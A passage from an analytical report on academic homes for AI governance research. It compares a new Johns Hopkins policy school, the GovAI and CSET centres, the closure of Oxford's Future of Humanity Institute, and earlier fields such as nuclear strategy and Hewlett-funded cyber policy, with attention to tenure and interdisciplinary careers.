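Doctoral students usually arrive with a degree in engineering, science or mathematics and then learn economics, statistics and decision analysis. Graduates work at universities, government agencies, national laboratories, consultancies and companies. A graduate could plausibly move from a thesis on testing AI models to a job testing them for a regulator.

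The department shows that a university can grant tenure for work between engineering and policy, but it had decades to build its reputation, much of it through research on energy, climate and risk. A lawyer who studies treaties or a philosopher who asks who should control advanced AI would also fit in poorly there, because they could not easily meet its technical expectations and would have few colleagues in their own subjects.

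### A new school at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins University is more open to such people at the School of Government and Policy it is building in Washington. The school plans to open in 2027 or 2028, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Inside An Elite University's Campaign To Bring Conservatives to Campus* (2026). In September 2025 it advertised for several tenure-track assistant professors in disciplines including law, philosophy and computer science. The advertisement, Johns Hopkins University's *Assistant Professor* (2025), listed "AI alignment and governance" among the topics of particular interest and accepted either a PhD or an American law degree. The school intends to grow to 35 full-time faculty.

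At least three of its appointments so far concern AI governance. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, announced in *hadfield joining johns hopkins university* in June 2024 that she would join both the new school and the computer science faculty. Her title is professor of AI alignment and governance. Seth Lazar, previously a professor of philosophy at the Australian National University, leads a research group on AI safety and governance, according to Johns Hopkins University's *Seth Lazar*.

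The third is Nicholas Caputo, an assistant professor. Johns Hopkins University's *Nicholas Caputo* lists a Harvard law degree and no doctorate. He studies how law can govern AI and how developers might use legal ideas to train it. He has published in both the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. A conventional law faculty might give him little credit for the machine-learning article, and a computer science department might not know how to judge the law article.

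A new school can hire this way partly because it has no established departments. RealClearInvestigations reported that departments at major American universities have almost total control over faculty hiring, and that the Johns Hopkins president has used persuasion and money to work around them. His main aim was to hire scholars with a wider range of political views. A new school also doesn't need to replace retiring specialists in established fields such as comparative politics.

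The disciplines remain, however. A June 2026 draft of the school's website listed 13 faculty members, not yet including Caputo, and six of them were economists. Some titles on the Johns Hopkins University list also name a discipline within the school, such as "SGP Philosophy" for Lazar. He and Hadfield had established themselves elsewhere before they arrived, Lazar partly through work on the ethics of war. Their appointments show that the school values AI governance, but are poor evidence that a beginner can build a career on it. Caputo's case will be better evidence, though on a normal timetable he would not face a tenure decision until the early 2030s.

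### Should policy schools be the field's main home?

The best argument for policy schools is that they bring together many of the experts AI governance needs. A lawyer drafting a duty to report AI accidents can ask an economist what it would cost and a scholar of public administration whether the agency has enough staff to read the reports. The schools' students may later run that agency. Student demand can also support permanent posts after a donor's money runs out. Harvard Kennedy School, for example, is adding a concentration in technology policy to its master's degree and will need someone to teach it every year.

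However, a policy school that relies on other disciplines to identify good work cannot easily give AI governance its own standards. Its professors still need to publish in journals that those disciplines respect. Several people told the Volcker Alliance that their schools increasingly judged research by the standards of economics, and one said that the tenure process pushed people towards large datasets and sophisticated statistics. These methods suit research on frontier AI no better in policy schools than in political science departments. Scholars who hope to influence officials may also neglect questions that no official is asking yet.

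These objections apply mainly to people at the start of their careers. Tenured professors and former officials who don't want tenure can ignore most of them. For a new researcher, a policy school is a safer choice if scholars in a discipline will also vouch for her. Daniel Schiff, who helped run the experiment on state legislators, earned his doctorate in Georgia Tech's School of Public Policy. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Schiff, 2026) lists his first faculty job as assistant professor of technology policy in Purdue University's political science department.

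## Two research centres: GovAI left Oxford and CSET stayed at Georgetown

A research centre can hire people to work on AI governance without needing an academic department to give them tenure. Many researchers at such centres hold grant-funded posts and teach little. Two of the best-known centres have both received money from Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left the University of Oxford in 2021 and is now a nonprofit in London. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has been part of Georgetown University in Washington since 2019.

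### From Yale to Oxford to London

GovAI grew out of a research group on the global politics of AI that started in 2016 at Yale, where Dafoe taught. In 2017 he joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and set up the Governance of AI Program, which GovAI succeeded in 2018. GovAI became the institute's largest team, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a final report by Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher.

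FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Bostrom had founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and he hired philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists. GovAI's subject was largely political. Dafoe was Associate Professor in the International Politics of AI, according to GovAI's history of itself. Garfinkel, who took over from him as acting director, listed seven of the centre's 2021 publications under political science and international relations, more than under any other heading, and had no heading for philosophy. One of the seven was Ding and Dafoe's article in *Security Studies* on how to tell which assets, from oil to AI, deserve attention from the highest levels of government.

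In 2021 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford said he could not hold both posts, and GovAI could not remain a university research centre unless he did. GovAI therefore decided to become an independent nonprofit. Its leaders had already considered doing so, because they expected much less administration and more freedom to expand. Most of GovAI's members also worked elsewhere by then, at other universities, companies and think tanks.

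GovAI did not give disciplinary mismatch as a reason for leaving, and its announcement contains no complaint that philosophers undervalued political research or held back anyone's career. Sandberg gives yet another reason, writing that GovAI left to escape bureaucratic restrictions that the philosophy faculty's administrators had imposed.

The two accounts are compatible, since GovAI also mentioned administration, and the faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising the year before. GovAI had reason to be tactful in 2021, because several people joining the nonprofit still worked at FHI and needed the university's approval. Sandberg had less reason to hold back because he wrote after the institute had closed. He does say that the disciplinary structure hindered recruitment, making senior hires from outside philosophy "nearly impossible to arrange". That would have seriously limited a centre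 that wanted senior political scientists, whether or not it contributed to the decision to leave.

At first the move changed little from day to day. GovAI stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in that building, acted as GovAI's temporary fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing money on its behalf. Garfinkel reported that GovAI had raised $3.8 million and had more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and planning new programmes.

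Dafoe was originally going to co-lead GovAI while working at DeepMind. A reader of the announcement objected that this would create a severe conflict of interest whenever GovAI studied the regulation of AI companies. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would stay out of the decisions it affected. By the relaunch, Dafoe had become president, an advisory role, and Garfinkel led the organisation. GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* now lists him as an affiliate and as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

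GovAI moved its main office to London in April 2025. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it ended that year with 40 full-time staff, including visitors, and spent $11.9 million, almost twice as much as in 2024. The report calls 2025 GovAI's first full year as an independent organisation, so the centre probably relied on a sponsor until some point in 2024.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

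The rest of FHI stayed at Oxford. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. Sandberg writes that much of the grant went unspent, because the faculty had few administrators to handle hiring and later stopped the hiring. In one case, FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could use a small grant that the funder and the university had both approved.

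The delays also affected research. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a forecasting project and wanted to extend it worldwide. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's history published in November 2024, reports that a donor offered to pay for the expansion. Part of the money would have gone to software engineers outside the university, which made the grant too complicated for Oxford to accept, and Kulveit never expanded the project.

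FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. After the freeze began in 2020, it lost its lead researchers and most of a promising group of junior ones. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The university did not explain the decision in detail. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere at Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the reason he was given was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. In 2023 the university had suspended him over a racist email he wrote in 1996, then told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. According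 to Bostrom, the university said the email had nothing to do with the closure. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted him.

Sandberg describes the closure as the end of a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he warns that his history is not unbiased and accepts some of the blame. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how colleagues would take its messages. Ough also found that staff annoyed the university by travelling without risk assessments, and that Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a programme for young researchers, said in a 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. The philosophy faculty's chair declined to comment, so the published accounts come mostly from people on FHI's side.

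Differences between disciplines probably made matters worse. Ough writes that FHI outgrew the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told him that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. However, the Global Priorities Institute, another young centre with an unusually broad subject, was still operating within the same faculty when Ough wrote. He calls it less eccentric and easier for academics to recognise, which suggests the faculty could tolerate an unfamiliar subject if the research was conventional in form.

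FHI's leaders discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university as GovAI had done. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. Bostrom later said he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

AI governance research continued in other units at Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists Robert Trager as co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, senior research fellow at the university's Blavatnik School of Government, and GovAI's lead on international governance, so a scholar can still work with both the university and the nonprofit.

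### CSET at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown to launch CSET. Its first head was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence services' research agency. Georgetown put the centre in its School of Foreign Service, the oldest school of international affairs in the United States. A centre on technology and security fitted there much more easily than GovAI did among philosophers at Oxford. Joel Hellman, the school's dean, said CSET helped the school fulfil its historic mission.

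Open Philanthropy later added $8 million and then $42 million. CSET said the last increase brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. Dewey Murdick, its director at the time, said the money let researchers work on the most important topics without being tied to short-term projects. At that point CSET was less than three years old, but it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

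CSET writes its reports mainly for officials, and many draw on data it collects itself. In 2025, its researchers examined nearly 3,000 contract awards to find out who was selling AI to the Chinese military. They found newer commercial suppliers alongside the traditional state-owned contractors, according to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The study needed people who could read Chinese, handle a large dataset and understand military procurement. CSET therefore employs translators and software engineers as well as researchers. It also publishes translations and free online tools, including one that tracks which countries make the parts and equipment needed for advanced chips.

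CSET is part of Georgetown, but its researchers hold posts such as research analyst, research fellow and senior fellow, which do not normally lead to tenure at American universities. An analyst who wanted tenure at Georgetown would usually have to win a separate faculty appointment, and it is unclear whether any CSET researcher has done so.

CSET's announced funding period ended in 2025, and its donor list for that year does not include Coefficient Giving. The largest gifts, of $1 million or more each, came from Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave between $100,000 and $1 million, as did the Hewlett Foundation and two others. Apple, the defence contractor Leidos and the chip company Nvidia gave smaller amounts. The list covers only gifts made in 2025, and CSET may have had money left from earlier grants. But its named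 donors are now more varied than in its first years, and some have a commercial interest in the subject it studies.

Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, replaced Murdick on an interim basis in September 2025, as CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) announced. Her plans for 2026 include more work on the security and governance of frontier AI, and a project that uses language models to extract information from scientific papers and spot new areas of research.

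### What each centre gained and gave up

| | GovAI | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Independent nonprofit | Part of a university school |
| Research posts | Three-month fellow, one-year research scholar, longer-term research fellow | Research analyst, research fellow, senior fellow |
| Main readers | Governments and AI companies, especially in Britain, the European Union and the United States | American officials, Congress and the armed forces |
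| Donors in 2025 | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, individuals | Foundations, individuals and companies |

GovAI could recruit and raise money faster after leaving Oxford because it no longer needed a faculty's permission. However, CSET grew faster at Georgetown than GovAI did after its departure. GovAI had about 30 full-time staff at the start of 2025, more than three years after it left. Much of the difference in growth must come from funding, because CSET started with $55 million and GovAI's nonprofit with $3.8 million.

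FHI is the more revealing comparison with CSET, because both had large grants and a university host. Georgetown used its grant to build a new centre and hire dozens of people, while Oxford's philosophy faculty struggled to spend the money it received for an existing institute. Georgetown also had a school that already worked on international affairs and a director used to running a government agency. Any of these differences, or the bad relations at Oxford, could explain the outcome. Two cases are too few to separate these causes, but CSET shows that a centre can grow quickly inside a university.

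Both centres have had to protect their independence from AI companies. After its relaunch, GovAI said that it did not accept money from private companies, and the funders it named for 2025 are all philanthropic. However, its researchers advise AI developers on their safety frameworks, which set out what risks a company will accept and how it will stay within those limits, and some former fellows have gone to work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A researcher hoping for a job at one of these companies might hesitate to criticise it, even if GovAI takes no money from it.

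CSET accepts company money directly. Nvidia, which sells the chips that American export controls restrict, gave it less than $15,000 in 2025, too little to matter much to an organisation of its size. Google.org's gift is a more serious concern. CSET says that it takes money only from donors who respect its intellectual independence, and Toner has said that CSET has no house view, so researchers can disagree even on contentious issues. Georgetown also has a reputation to protect, but it could someday close the centre.

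GovAI's biggest loss was probably its direct connection to doctoral training. FHI began paying for doctoral scholarships at Oxford in 2018, and the students came from law, engineering, computer science, medicine and zoology. Garfinkel earned an Oxford doctorate in international relations, and Ding worked with Dafoe during his. GovAI cannot award degrees. It offers three-month fellowships in which people carry out a supervised research project, but that is too short to learn the methods that a political science department expects. About 18,000 people applied in 2025, and GovAI's annual report lists 81 fellows for that year, although the director's introduction to the report gives 74.

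Georgetown awards doctorates, but at American universities professors usually do the formal supervision. CSET's analysts may be able to help doctoral students but not supervise them. If so, the centre gains less from its university than it first appears to.

Neither centre offers much job security. GovAI appoints research scholars for one year, and in 2025 it moved three former scholars into more permanent roles. FHI hired people for two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg defends this practice because it let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates when Oxford's rules made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. The rest had to find new jobs after working on subjects that few departments recognised.

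FHI researchers lost their grant-funded posts while grant money remained unspent, because Oxford would not let the institute hire or renew contracts. GovAI's staff no longer face that risk, but if a major funder withdraws, they have no university to move them to another job or cover their salaries for a few months. CSET's staff depend on both donors and Georgetown.

Both centres have good access to government. In 2025 Toner testified to a House subcommittee about protecting trade secrets in AI, a colleague testified to a Senate committee about Chinese technology transfer, and CSET's researchers regularly advised military leaders. In CSET's first few years, some of its staff left for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. GovAI has seconded staff to Britain's technology department and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Its policy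 director, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Jade Leung, who worked on the Oxford programme in 2017, now advises the British prime minister on AI and is chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute.

Dafoe and several FHI colleagues had presented their work to the British parliament while at Oxford, so GovAI did not need to leave the university for this kind of access. Being near officials may matter more than legal status. CSET has always been in Washington, and GovAI, which had moved to London, planned to open a Washington office in 2026.

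GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields. Fellows are carefully chosen, and some would surely have found such work without the fellowship. CSET has named the places its former staff went but has not said how many went to each. Neither centre has reported how many of its alumni hold tenure-track posts, which is what a young researcher choosing between a centre and a department would most want to know.

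## Two earlier policy fields: nuclear strategy and cybersecurity

Before AI governance, American researchers had built policy fields around two other dangerous technologies. Nuclear strategy began in the late 1940s, largely outside universities, and had a fairly secure place in political science by the 1980s. Cybersecurity policy grew quickly after 2014, when the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a philanthropy, began paying universities to study and teach it. Hewlett's money helped produce courses and graduates, but in 2021 its evaluators still named tenure decisions as an obstacle.

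### How nuclear strategy became an academic specialty

The US Army Air Forces set up RAND to keep scientists working on military problems after the Second World War, and RAND became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It hired economists, mathematicians, physicists and political scientists, gave them access to secret information and had them work on the same projects. Their careers there did not depend on publishing in any one discipline's journals.

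Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained in mathematical logic, led one of the best-known projects in the early 1950s. The Air Force planned to fly its bombers from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union, which made the flights shorter. Wohlstetter's team compared the cost of several basing arrangements, taking into account how many bombers would survive a surprise attack. The overseas bases did badly because Soviet aircraft could destroy the bombers on the ground. The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refuelling. The study helped establish the idea that deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive an attack.

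Thomas Schelling spent a year at RAND in the late 1950s and published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. He argued that a country can strengthen a threat by giving up the option of backing down. He also explained how two countries that both wanted peace might still go to war because each feared the other was about to strike first. Both countries therefore gain if each side's weapons are safe from surprise attack. Schelling was a professor of economics at Harvard, and economists could recognise a theory of bargaining as work in their own field.

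In *The Renaissance of Security Studies* (1991), Stephen Walt, a political scientist then at the University of Chicago, described a golden age of security studies from the mid-1950s to the mid-1960s, followed by a decline. The theorists of deterrence had run short of new ideas, and the Vietnam War made the study of military force unpopular on campus. The early strategists had also trained few doctoral students. RAND, where many of them had worked, had no doctoral programme until 1970.

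In the 1970s the Ford Foundation funded university centres that worked on arms control and international security. At Harvard, the biochemist Paul Doty used its money to start a programme on science and international affairs, which launched the journal *International Security* in 1976. Specialists could publish long, peer-reviewed historical studies there. The centres gave young scholars time to write, while political science departments trained them and awarded their doctorates. Some four decades later, Jeffrey Ding, who presented AI as a great-power issue, held a fellowship at a similar centre at Stanford.

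Walt thought the field had recovered by 1991. Besides Ford's grants, he credited the end of the Vietnam War, the collapse of détente, better access to archives and a closer connection with the rest of social science. Interest was already rising when the grants arrived, so nobody can say how much the field would have grown without them. Walt was also a security scholar reviewing his own specialty, and he judged its health mainly from its research, which is indirect evidence about jobs.

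The recovery of security studies also depended on keeping its subject narrow. Walt defined the field as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". Edward Kolodziej, another political scientist, objected in 1992 that this left out too many threats to people's security. But a narrow definition helps hiring committees in international relations see where a scholar of military force fits. Even so, security studies never became a separate discipline.

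### Did political science turn away from policy?

Michael Desch, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, thinks the field's place in the discipline made it less useful to government. In *Technique Trumps Relevance* (2015) and the book *Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019), he argued that American social scientists help the government most during wars and other periods of danger, and write more for each other in quieter times. As political science became more professional, it rewarded scholars for sophisticated methods, and they began to choose questions that suited those methods. Desch regards the nuclear strategists' more abstract theories as an early example.

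Part of Desch's evidence comes from a survey of former senior national security officials that he and Paul Avey published in 2014. The officials found case studies and knowledge of particular regions more useful than formal models or statistics. This supports Desch's claim about what officials like to read, but it is weaker evidence about what influences them, since an official may use an idea for years without knowing that it came from a mathematical model.

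Erik Voeten of Georgetown University replied to Desch's article with *Rigor Is Not the Enemy of Relevance* (2015), arguing that scholars don't have to choose between the two. The history of arms control gives this view some support. Schelling's reasoning about surprise attack was abstract, but it applied directly to decisions about which weapons to build. Coe and Vaynman's mathematical theory of inspections appeared in a leading political science journal, and specialists in AI verification were using it six years later.

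Desch's argument is more convincing as an account of careers. A junior scholar can write work that is both rigorous and useful, but her department will promote her for the rigour. If she has time for either a third journal article or a briefing for a Senate committee, she has good reason to write the article.

### What the Hewlett Foundation wanted to build

Cybersecurity had plenty of experts in 2014, but most worked either on national security for governments or on protecting companies' own networks, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*. Few nonprofits worked on the subject. Hewlett's staff saw three problems. Governments and companies were spending heavily on security without a clear plan. Very few people understood both the technology and the policy. Those who did had no community of their own, and technical and policy experts sometimes distrusted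 each other.

Hewlett's Cyber Initiative ran from 2014 to 2023 and cost $163.6 million. According to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), $157 million went to 344 grants and $6.6 million to 74 contracts. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley each received one $15 million grant to build a centre. The other 341 grants averaged about $330,000. Hewlett defined the field broadly so that scholars of encryption, surveillance, privacy and internet governance could consider themselves part of it.

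The Hewlett Foundation at first combined the three large grants with small ones to many other organisations. In November 2017, after several major security breaches and Russian interference in the 2016 American election, its board renewed the initiative a year early and set a budget of $10 million a year until 2023. In its announcement, the foundation admitted that it had tried to do too much and said it would give larger and longer grants to fewer organisations.

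Hewlett's new strategy had three aims: strong institutions that could advise policymakers, a supply of people trained in both technology and policy, and better ways of explaining the subject to officials and the public. Hewlett chose several think tanks as long-term partners, including CSET and the Carnegie Endowment. It said readers should judge the result in 2023 by new degrees, rising enrolment and, most of all, good jobs for people who made a career of cyber policy.

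### The first evaluation: doubts about universities

By the time of the renewal, Hewlett already had a critical assessment of its grants to universities. It had hired the consultancy Camber Collective to examine its efforts to connect experts with each other and with policymakers. For *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), the consultants read grant documents and confidentially interviewed more than 30 people, about half of them grantees. They relied heavily on the interviews because half of the grants they examined had not yet produced a written report.

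The three $15 million grants were about 70% of the money Hewlett had approved by then, and many interviewees did not understand why. More than half, including many academics, said that universities did too little research of use to policymakers, made too little effort to reach them, or worked too slowly. All the former policymakers had serious doubts about academic writing on cybersecurity, but they were a small group. The consultants listed only six interviewees from government policymaking and two from the armed forces or intelligence.

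One former official worked 20-hour days and read only a few internal papers. When he needed advice, he called one of about 20 experts he already knew. Other officials described a similar habit. If they were typical, a researcher gains influence mainly by getting to know officials, and a tenure committee has no obvious way to give her credit for that.

The consultants found that some smaller grants had done more in a short time. Harvard's Berkman Center brought together academics, activists, company staff and intelligence officials for seven- or eight-hour meetings. The group wrote *Don't Panic*, a report on encryption that attracted press coverage and led to testimony in Congress. The evaluation gives two figures for its cost, $380,000 and $500,000. The comparison was harsh on the three universities. They had started only two years earlier and were supposed to train a generation of experts,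 and a new degree takes longer to produce results than a single report.

Government fellowships also worked well. The Hewlett Foundation paid for Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford computer scientist, to spend 18 months in the enforcement division of the Federal Communications Commission. He thought he had more influence there than before. Several interviewees doubted that a few scattered fellows could change much and wanted a larger group. Most interviewees also thought it was easier to teach policy to engineers than engineering to lawyers and political scientists.

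An influential expert at one of the three universities worked across disciplines, knew many policymakers and did research they could use, which was what Hewlett hoped to encourage. But he could not get tenure because no department suited his work, and colleagues who kept to one discipline had done better. He would advise students against following the same path. Another leading academic complained that the field had no way to show employers whether a lawyer or economist really understood cybersecurity.

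The tenure story comes from one anonymous person, and his university might have explained it differently. Still, Hewlett had given the university $15 million to bring disciplines together, and the money evidently had not changed what the departments rewarded. A department can accept a share of a new centre without promising tenure to the people who work there.

### Tenure and the supply of graduates

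Hewlett later made nearly 60 grants to more than 20 universities for interdisciplinary teaching, according to the foundation's *Building the cyber policy talent pipeline*. In 2020 it hired two consultants, Jodi Nelson and Claire McGuinnes, to find out how well this was working. They mapped interdisciplinary programmes at American universities, including some Hewlett had not funded, and looked at what had helped or hindered them.

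The consultants found three main barriers, according to the Hewlett Foundation's summary of the study. Tenure decisions did not encourage interdisciplinary work, programmes struggled to win the support of university leaders, and money was hard to find. They noted that none of these barriers was unique to cybersecurity. The finding about tenure matches the complaint in the 2016 interviews, but the summary does not give the number of scholars affected by the tenure problem. A count would have had to include scholars who changed their subject or left academia before a tenure committee considered them.

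The study also challenged Hewlett's choice of universities. It found no support for the assumption that elite universities were best placed to teach cybersecurity across disciplines, according to a passage Tony Coulson quoted to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives (Coulson, 2021). Coulson ran the cybersecurity centre at California State University, San Bernardino, which the study praised, so he had an interest in quoting it. But his university did teach the subject through criminal justice, business, public administration and computing, and its enrolment grew from 10 students to more than 600 in about 12 years.

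A less prestigious university may find this kind of teaching easier because it puts less weight on publishing in a few leading journals. Its students also need jobs soon after they graduate, which gives it a reason to ask employers what to teach. But few professors at leading research universities trained at such a university, so its success might not change the standards there.

The consultants recommended more support for public universities and for colleges whose students are mostly not white. In 2022 and 2023 Hewlett gave $5 million to $6 million each to four such institutions, including Spelman College and Florida International University. Some interviewees in the final evaluation wished Hewlett had funded them earlier, because the four had little time to benefit from its contacts and advice.

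### The final evaluation: more graduates, few jobs

The consultancy Informing Change began the final evaluation in the summer of 2022. It reviewed internal documents and earlier studies, used survey data from Camber Collective, and interviewed Hewlett's staff, a sample of grantees, consultants who had supported the initiative, and other funders. Most interviewees had received money from Hewlett, worked for it or shared its aims. Grantees know best what their grants paid for, but they have reason to judge a funder favorably and cannot know what would have happened without the money.

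The interviewees agreed that universities had started more programmes in cyber policy, partly because of Hewlett. Enrolment had risen at the universities it funded, and more students graduated each year. Many of them were confident the academic programmes would survive after Hewlett left. Informing Change was less sure about the think tanks, which might not have enough money to continue.

Demand for the graduates was still low, which was a serious shortcoming because Hewlett had named good jobs as the most important test. One expert saw a new supply of trained people but wanted them to have more help finding work. Coulson had told Congress that the United States was short of about 500,000 cybersecurity staff, but employers mostly wanted people to protect networks, and a degree that combined some computing with law and international relations was not an obvious qualification for that.

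Grantees also thought that technical and policy experts remained divided, although the gap had narrowed. Teaching had the same problem. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which Hewlett had founded with one of its large grants, compared 17 degree programmes at universities the foundation supported. According to the Hewlett Foundation, it concluded that the programmes needed to connect technical and policy approaches better. This criticism is more credible because the Berkeley researchers had an interest in making the programmes look good.

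Hewlett acknowledged that it could prove little about the effect of its grants. Public interest in cybersecurity rose sharply during those ten years, and universities would have responded to that even without the grants. Hewlett concluded that it had both helped create this interest and benefited from it. A stronger test would have compared universities that received grants with similar ones that applied unsuccessfully. Even that might have missed some effects, because the grants may also have encouraged rival universities to start programmes.

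Some interviewees thought the first grants were too big. Other foundations may have seen $45 million go to three universities and concluded that the field did not need their money. They might have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners at the start. Instead, the field depended heavily on Hewlett, which had always intended to stop funding it.

Neither the 2016 evaluation nor the executive summary of the 2023 one counts the tenure-track posts that universities created with Hewlett's money. Such a count would show whether the grants had led to permanent careers. Enrolment figures would not, because enrolment can rise while lecturers on short contracts do the teaching. The centres at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley all outlived the initiative, but Stanford lost staff in 2024 when it cut back its Internet Observatory, a team in the Cyber Policy Center that studied the abuse of online platforms.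 The team had faced lawsuits and a congressional investigation, and its founding grants were running out.

In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) returned to the subject on a larger scale, announcing that it aimed to give independent institutions $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It had already made $10 million in exploratory grants. Hewlett has also funded the Tech Futures Lab at Stanford's Hoover Institution, where the political scientist Amy Zegart wants to replace what she considers fear and conjecture about technology with better evidence.

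### What carries over to AI governance

AI governance, like cybersecurity policy, fits less easily within a single discipline than nuclear strategy does. A scholar of deterrence could present almost all her work as international relations. Research on encryption could belong to law, computer science, economics or international relations, and research on how to inspect an AI developer is similarly divided. A donor who wants to help AI governance scholars get tenure should therefore ask which department will judge them before paying for a centre. The donor could also make part of a grant conditional on permanent posts.

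The decline of nuclear strategy in the late 1960s shows why a field needs to train successors. RAND brought disciplines together very successfully but produced few people to continue the work. GovAI now has the same weakness because it cannot award doctorates. Ford's centres worked better partly because they were close to departments that could train people and later hire them.

Nuclear strategists also had better access to information than AI governance scholars do. Governments owned the weapons, and RAND's staff could see secret documents about them. Private companies build most frontier AI, and an outside scholar may have no way to see how a developer tests its models. She can learn more by working for the company, but may then be unable to publish what she finds or criticise her employer.

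The biggest difference is the commercial demand for AI. Companies that build or use it need people who can write safety policies, interpret new laws and deal with regulators, and some pay much better than universities. Graduates in AI governance may therefore find work more easily than those in cyber policy did. But the shortage of cybersecurity staff did little to help Hewlett's policy graduates find jobs, and a company that is short of machine-learning engineers will not necessarily hire someone who studies treaties. Companies that do want governance researchers also compete with universities for people who might have taught the next group of students.

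## Does working across disciplines slow an academic career?

A hypothetical scholar of AI governance comes up for tenure with seven publications. Two are law review articles on the penalties a developer should face for hiding a dangerous test result. One, in an international relations journal, is about why governments refuse foreign inspectors. Another, written with three computer scientists, is about using a data centre's electricity consumption to estimate what it is training. The other three are reports for government agencies on how to inspect AI developers.

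All seven deal with how outsiders can find out what a developer is doing and what should happen if it breaks the rules, but each employer would probably give full credit for only part of the record.

| | Law school | Political science department | Policy school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two law review articles | Main evidence | Little weight, because students chose them | Full weight if lawyers assess them |
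| International relations article | Welcome extra | Main evidence | Full weight |
| Paper with computer scientists | Hard to judge | Hard to judge | Some weight if her own share is clear |
| Three government reports | Mostly public service | Mostly public service | Some weight, but less than articles |

A law school might want only one or two more articles. A political science department would count only one article in its field, which is too few for tenure at most research universities. A policy school would probably value the whole record most, but would first have to decide which discipline's standards to apply.

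Asking for letters from several fields can hurt a candidate who works across them, even though it seems fair. Suppose a policy school is reviewing a scholar who studies the inspection of AI developers, and it writes to two lawyers, two scholars of international relations and two computer scientists. Each compares her with specialists at the same stage. The lawyers like her two articles but know people who have written five. The international relations scholars say much the same about her one article, and the computer scientists suspect that her co-authors did the engineering. All six write honest, mildly favourable letters, but none of them calls her one of the best in the field. The committee may conclude that she is second-rate in three subjects, although nobody has asked whether she is the best person working on her own topic.

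A tenure candidate who works across disciplines would do better with reviewers who work across the same ones. *SoK* (2025), which sets out the aims of the computer science and law research community, acknowledges that tenure cases are often harder to make in new and interdisciplinary fields. It tells department chairs that senior members of the community can write letters and have done so before. It adds that many of the community's tenure-track scholars have published in a leading computer science or law venue, so a chair can also defend them by ordinary standards. AI governance has fewer senior scholars to ask, and some of them will have written papers with the candidate.

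### Fewer papers and more citations

The Hewlett Foundation's consultants named tenure decisions as an obstacle for people like her. Other studies have measured what happens to interdisciplinary researchers, mostly in the sciences. Several of them judge how interdisciplinary a paper is from the works it cites, using the index

1 − Σ sᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of references that belong to field i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of fields i and j on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every pairing of fields, including each field with itself. A paper that cites only law scores 0. If half of a paper's references are to law and half to political science, and the similarity of the two fields is 0.6, the sum is 0.8 and the paper scores 0.2. If the second field is instead computer science, with a similarity to law of 0.1, the paper scores 0.45. (These similarities are invented.) A paper therefore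 scores higher for combining distant fields than for combining neighbouring ones.

In *Prominent but Less Productive*, a draft of an article published in 2017, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) applied this index to about 32,000 articles by 854 researchers, all of whom belonged to university research centres with links to industry. A researcher at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity had 24 articles and 297 citations, compared with 26 articles and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile. But publishing fewer papers also reduces citations, and once Leahey and colleagues included that loss, the total effect of interdisciplinarity on citations was slightly negative.

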